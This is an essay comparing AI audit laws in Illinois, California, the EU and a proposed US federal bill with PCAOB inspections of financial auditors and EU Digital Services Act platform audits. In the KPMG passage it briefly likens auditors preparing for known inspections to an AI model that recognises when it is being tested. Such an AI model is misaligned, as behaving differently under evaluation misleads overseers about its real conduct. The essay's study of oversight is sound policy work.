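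The developer hires an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. But the developer may forbid note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The audit section doesn't mention interviews with staff. The bill protects safety employees who report dangers to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but that list doesn't include the auditor.

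The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, with a reason for each type of redaction, and to send the redacted copy to the state. A bad report isn't itself a violation, but it might give the attorney general a reason to investigate whether the developer broke the law by breaking the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so embarrassment will probably matter more than the fine.

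Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from asking developers to document their safety processes to asking them to demonstrate that the processes work as intended. That is an improvement, since an outsider will check whether a company does what it says. But the developer still writes the framework, so a company that makes weak commitments can pass the audit by keeping them.

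California's two new laws regulate auditors more than developers. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, and to develop procedures for suspending those that do poor work or have serious conflicts of interest. Under the text reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire a verifier, so none has to show one anything. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Verifiers must send the state a yearly report on their own methods and funding, but not on what they found at particular companies.

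In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This could encourage careful developers to get an audit before anything goes wrong. It could also attract developers who want legal protection without much scrutiny, unless courts look at how thorough the audit was and what it found. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the law would have had a state commission publish both minimum standards and more demanding ones. Under the final law, the agency mainly chooses criteria for auditors.

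AB 1405 creates the registry of auditors, and from 2029 nobody will be able to sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the registry. A careless auditor could therefore lose its livelihood, but these laws set no specific consequence for a developer that gets a terrible audit report. MLex (2026) treats the laws as groundwork for later audit requirements. That seems right, and it fits the defenders' reply to Alfour.

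**The European Union.** The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but allows them to do this themselves. The Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, goes further. Developers that sign it promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model too, with adequate access, information and time. There are two exemptions:

- The model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process.
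- The developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exemptions are sensible in principle. Testing every minor update from scratch would waste evaluators' time, and a developer can't hire an evaluator if none is available. But the developer is the first to judge whether its model is as safe as the last one, and in such a small field there may often be no evaluator free. The developer has to give the EU's AI Office its reasons for using an exemption, which is some protection if the office reads them sceptically.

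The AI Office also receives any available reports from the outside evaluators. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they themselves judge its risks acceptable, so a bad report doesn't block a release by itself. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither Illinois nor California gives its regulators powers close to these, though their effect will depend on how willing the Commission is to use them.

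The federal FRONTIER Act was still before House committees in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent compliance audit. For the largest developers, licensed verifiers would assess whether each framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the developer followed it, according to King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. A verifier could then fail a developer for having a weak policy, which an Illinois auditor can't do.

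The bill specifies less about what happens after a finding. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work turned out badly. But Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make developers close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly objects that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. It welcomes a requirement for the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the industry.

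Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the bill would begin too late without records made at the time of a decision. An auditor who arrives months after a release can't check why managers overruled a warning if nobody wrote anything down, and managers could easily make their reasons sound better afterward. Requiring these records would take little effort. OpenAI, which would have to undergo the bill's independent audits, has endorsed them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It may expect the audits to be useful, or may simply not expect them to hurt the company.

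### What inspections did for American audits

Local Law 144 showed that a mandate with weak enforcement can produce very little. Financial auditing is a better test of what a serious mandate can do. American law has required listed companies to have outside audits since the 1930s, and Enron met that requirement every year until it collapsed. Congress then created the PCAOB to check the auditors.

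Every year the PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose mostly riskier audits, pick some at random, and focus on the parts where mistakes are most likely. They read the auditor's files and question the people who did the work. In the most serious kind of deficiency, the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still have been right, but the auditor didn't know whether they were.

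The consequences come in stages. The board publishes the deficiencies it found in individual audits, without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's general quality controls secret for 12 months, and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. In serious cases it can fine a firm or ban it from auditing listed companies. An AI regulator could copy the second stage fairly easily, with a shorter deadline. The developer could keep the finding private by fixing the fault, and the regulator wouldn't need to win a lawsuit to act on it.

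After two decades, inspectors still find many audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. In 2024 they found such serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they examined, down from 46% the year before. Even at the four largest American firms, which have the most resources, the rate was 20%, down from 26%. These figures overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors look for risky ones.

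Several studies suggest that audits would be worse without inspections:

- Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with foreign auditors in countries that kept it out. The first group was more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls, and its clients showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits.
- DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that after inspectors criticised a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm became more likely to issue a bad opinion on controls at clients whose accounts were in fact wrong.
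- DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 reforms, and that they had tended to do worse work than those that stayed.

Lamoreaux's study is probably the most relevant to AI, because the two groups of auditors faced similar American rules but only one group's work could be checked. The countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is less clean than in the Gujarat experiment. But the two studies reach similar conclusions about second checks on the auditor, which none of the AI laws clearly requires.

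Punishing one firm seems to achieve less. In 2007 the board fined Deloitte $1 million over a single audit. Boone, Khurana and Raman (2015) found that Deloitte then had more trouble keeping and attracting clients and that its fees grew more slowly, but found little evidence that its audits improved relative to those of its main rivals. The rivals may have improved as well, or Deloitte's audits may already have been about as good as theirs, leaving it no special fault to correct.

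Auditors can also prepare for inspections instead of improving their audits. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information with him, and over the next two years KPMG staff obtained lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. They reviewed and reworked some of those files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. If the scheme had lasted, KPMG's deficiency rate could have fallen without any improvement in the audits the board didn't plan to inspect. A model that recognises when it is being tested poses a similar problem.

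A mandate also creates customers for auditors who will sign anything. In May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission shut down BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm with hundreds of listed clients. It found that the firm had broken auditing standards in at least three-quarters of the more than 1,500 filings it examined, sometimes by copying the previous year's files and changing the dates. All of those clients could say they had been independently audited. Illinois will need a way to identify such auditors, because the engrossed bill requires "demonstrated competence" but lets the developer judge who has it.

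### Audits of large platforms in the EU

The closest existing model for the AI laws may be the EU's Digital Services Act, which Cooley cites as a forerunner of the Illinois law. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Each must pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance with the act, including its duty to assess and reduce risks to society.

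The platform chooses its auditor, but the auditor can't have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and answer its questions. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the auditor has to recommend specific changes, and the platform has one month to set out in a formally adopted report how it will carry them out. If the platform rejects a recommendation, it has to justify this and describe any alternative steps. It later publishes both the audit and its response.

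This duty to respond is modest but useful. A platform can still reject a recommendation, but it has to reply, and a regulator can see which recommendations it keeps rejecting. Under the Illinois bill, auditors also make recommendations, but developers don't have to respond to them.

In the first audits, published in late 2024, many platforms received a negative overall opinion, partly because a single failed obligation is enough for one under the EU's rules. The overall opinion is therefore fairly uninformative, since a platform with one small failure gets the same grade as a platform with twenty serious ones. Readers have to go through hundreds of pages to tell them apart.

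The auditors were less useful on the vaguest and most important duties. The act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" steps against risks such as harm to children, but doesn't say how much harm is acceptable. Auditors often relied on the platform's definitions and benchmarks, and so tended to check whether it had a process for reducing a risk rather than whether the risk had fallen. Most of them came from large accounting firms, which are used to checking processes. Some also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, even though the public most wanted a second opinion on those.

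A negative audit opinion doesn't automatically lead to a fine. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act, but it has to establish the breach itself. In December 2025 it issued its first such fine, €120 million against X, for failings including a misleading verification badge and an inadequate public record of advertisements. It had opened its investigation two years earlier, before any auditor had reported on X.
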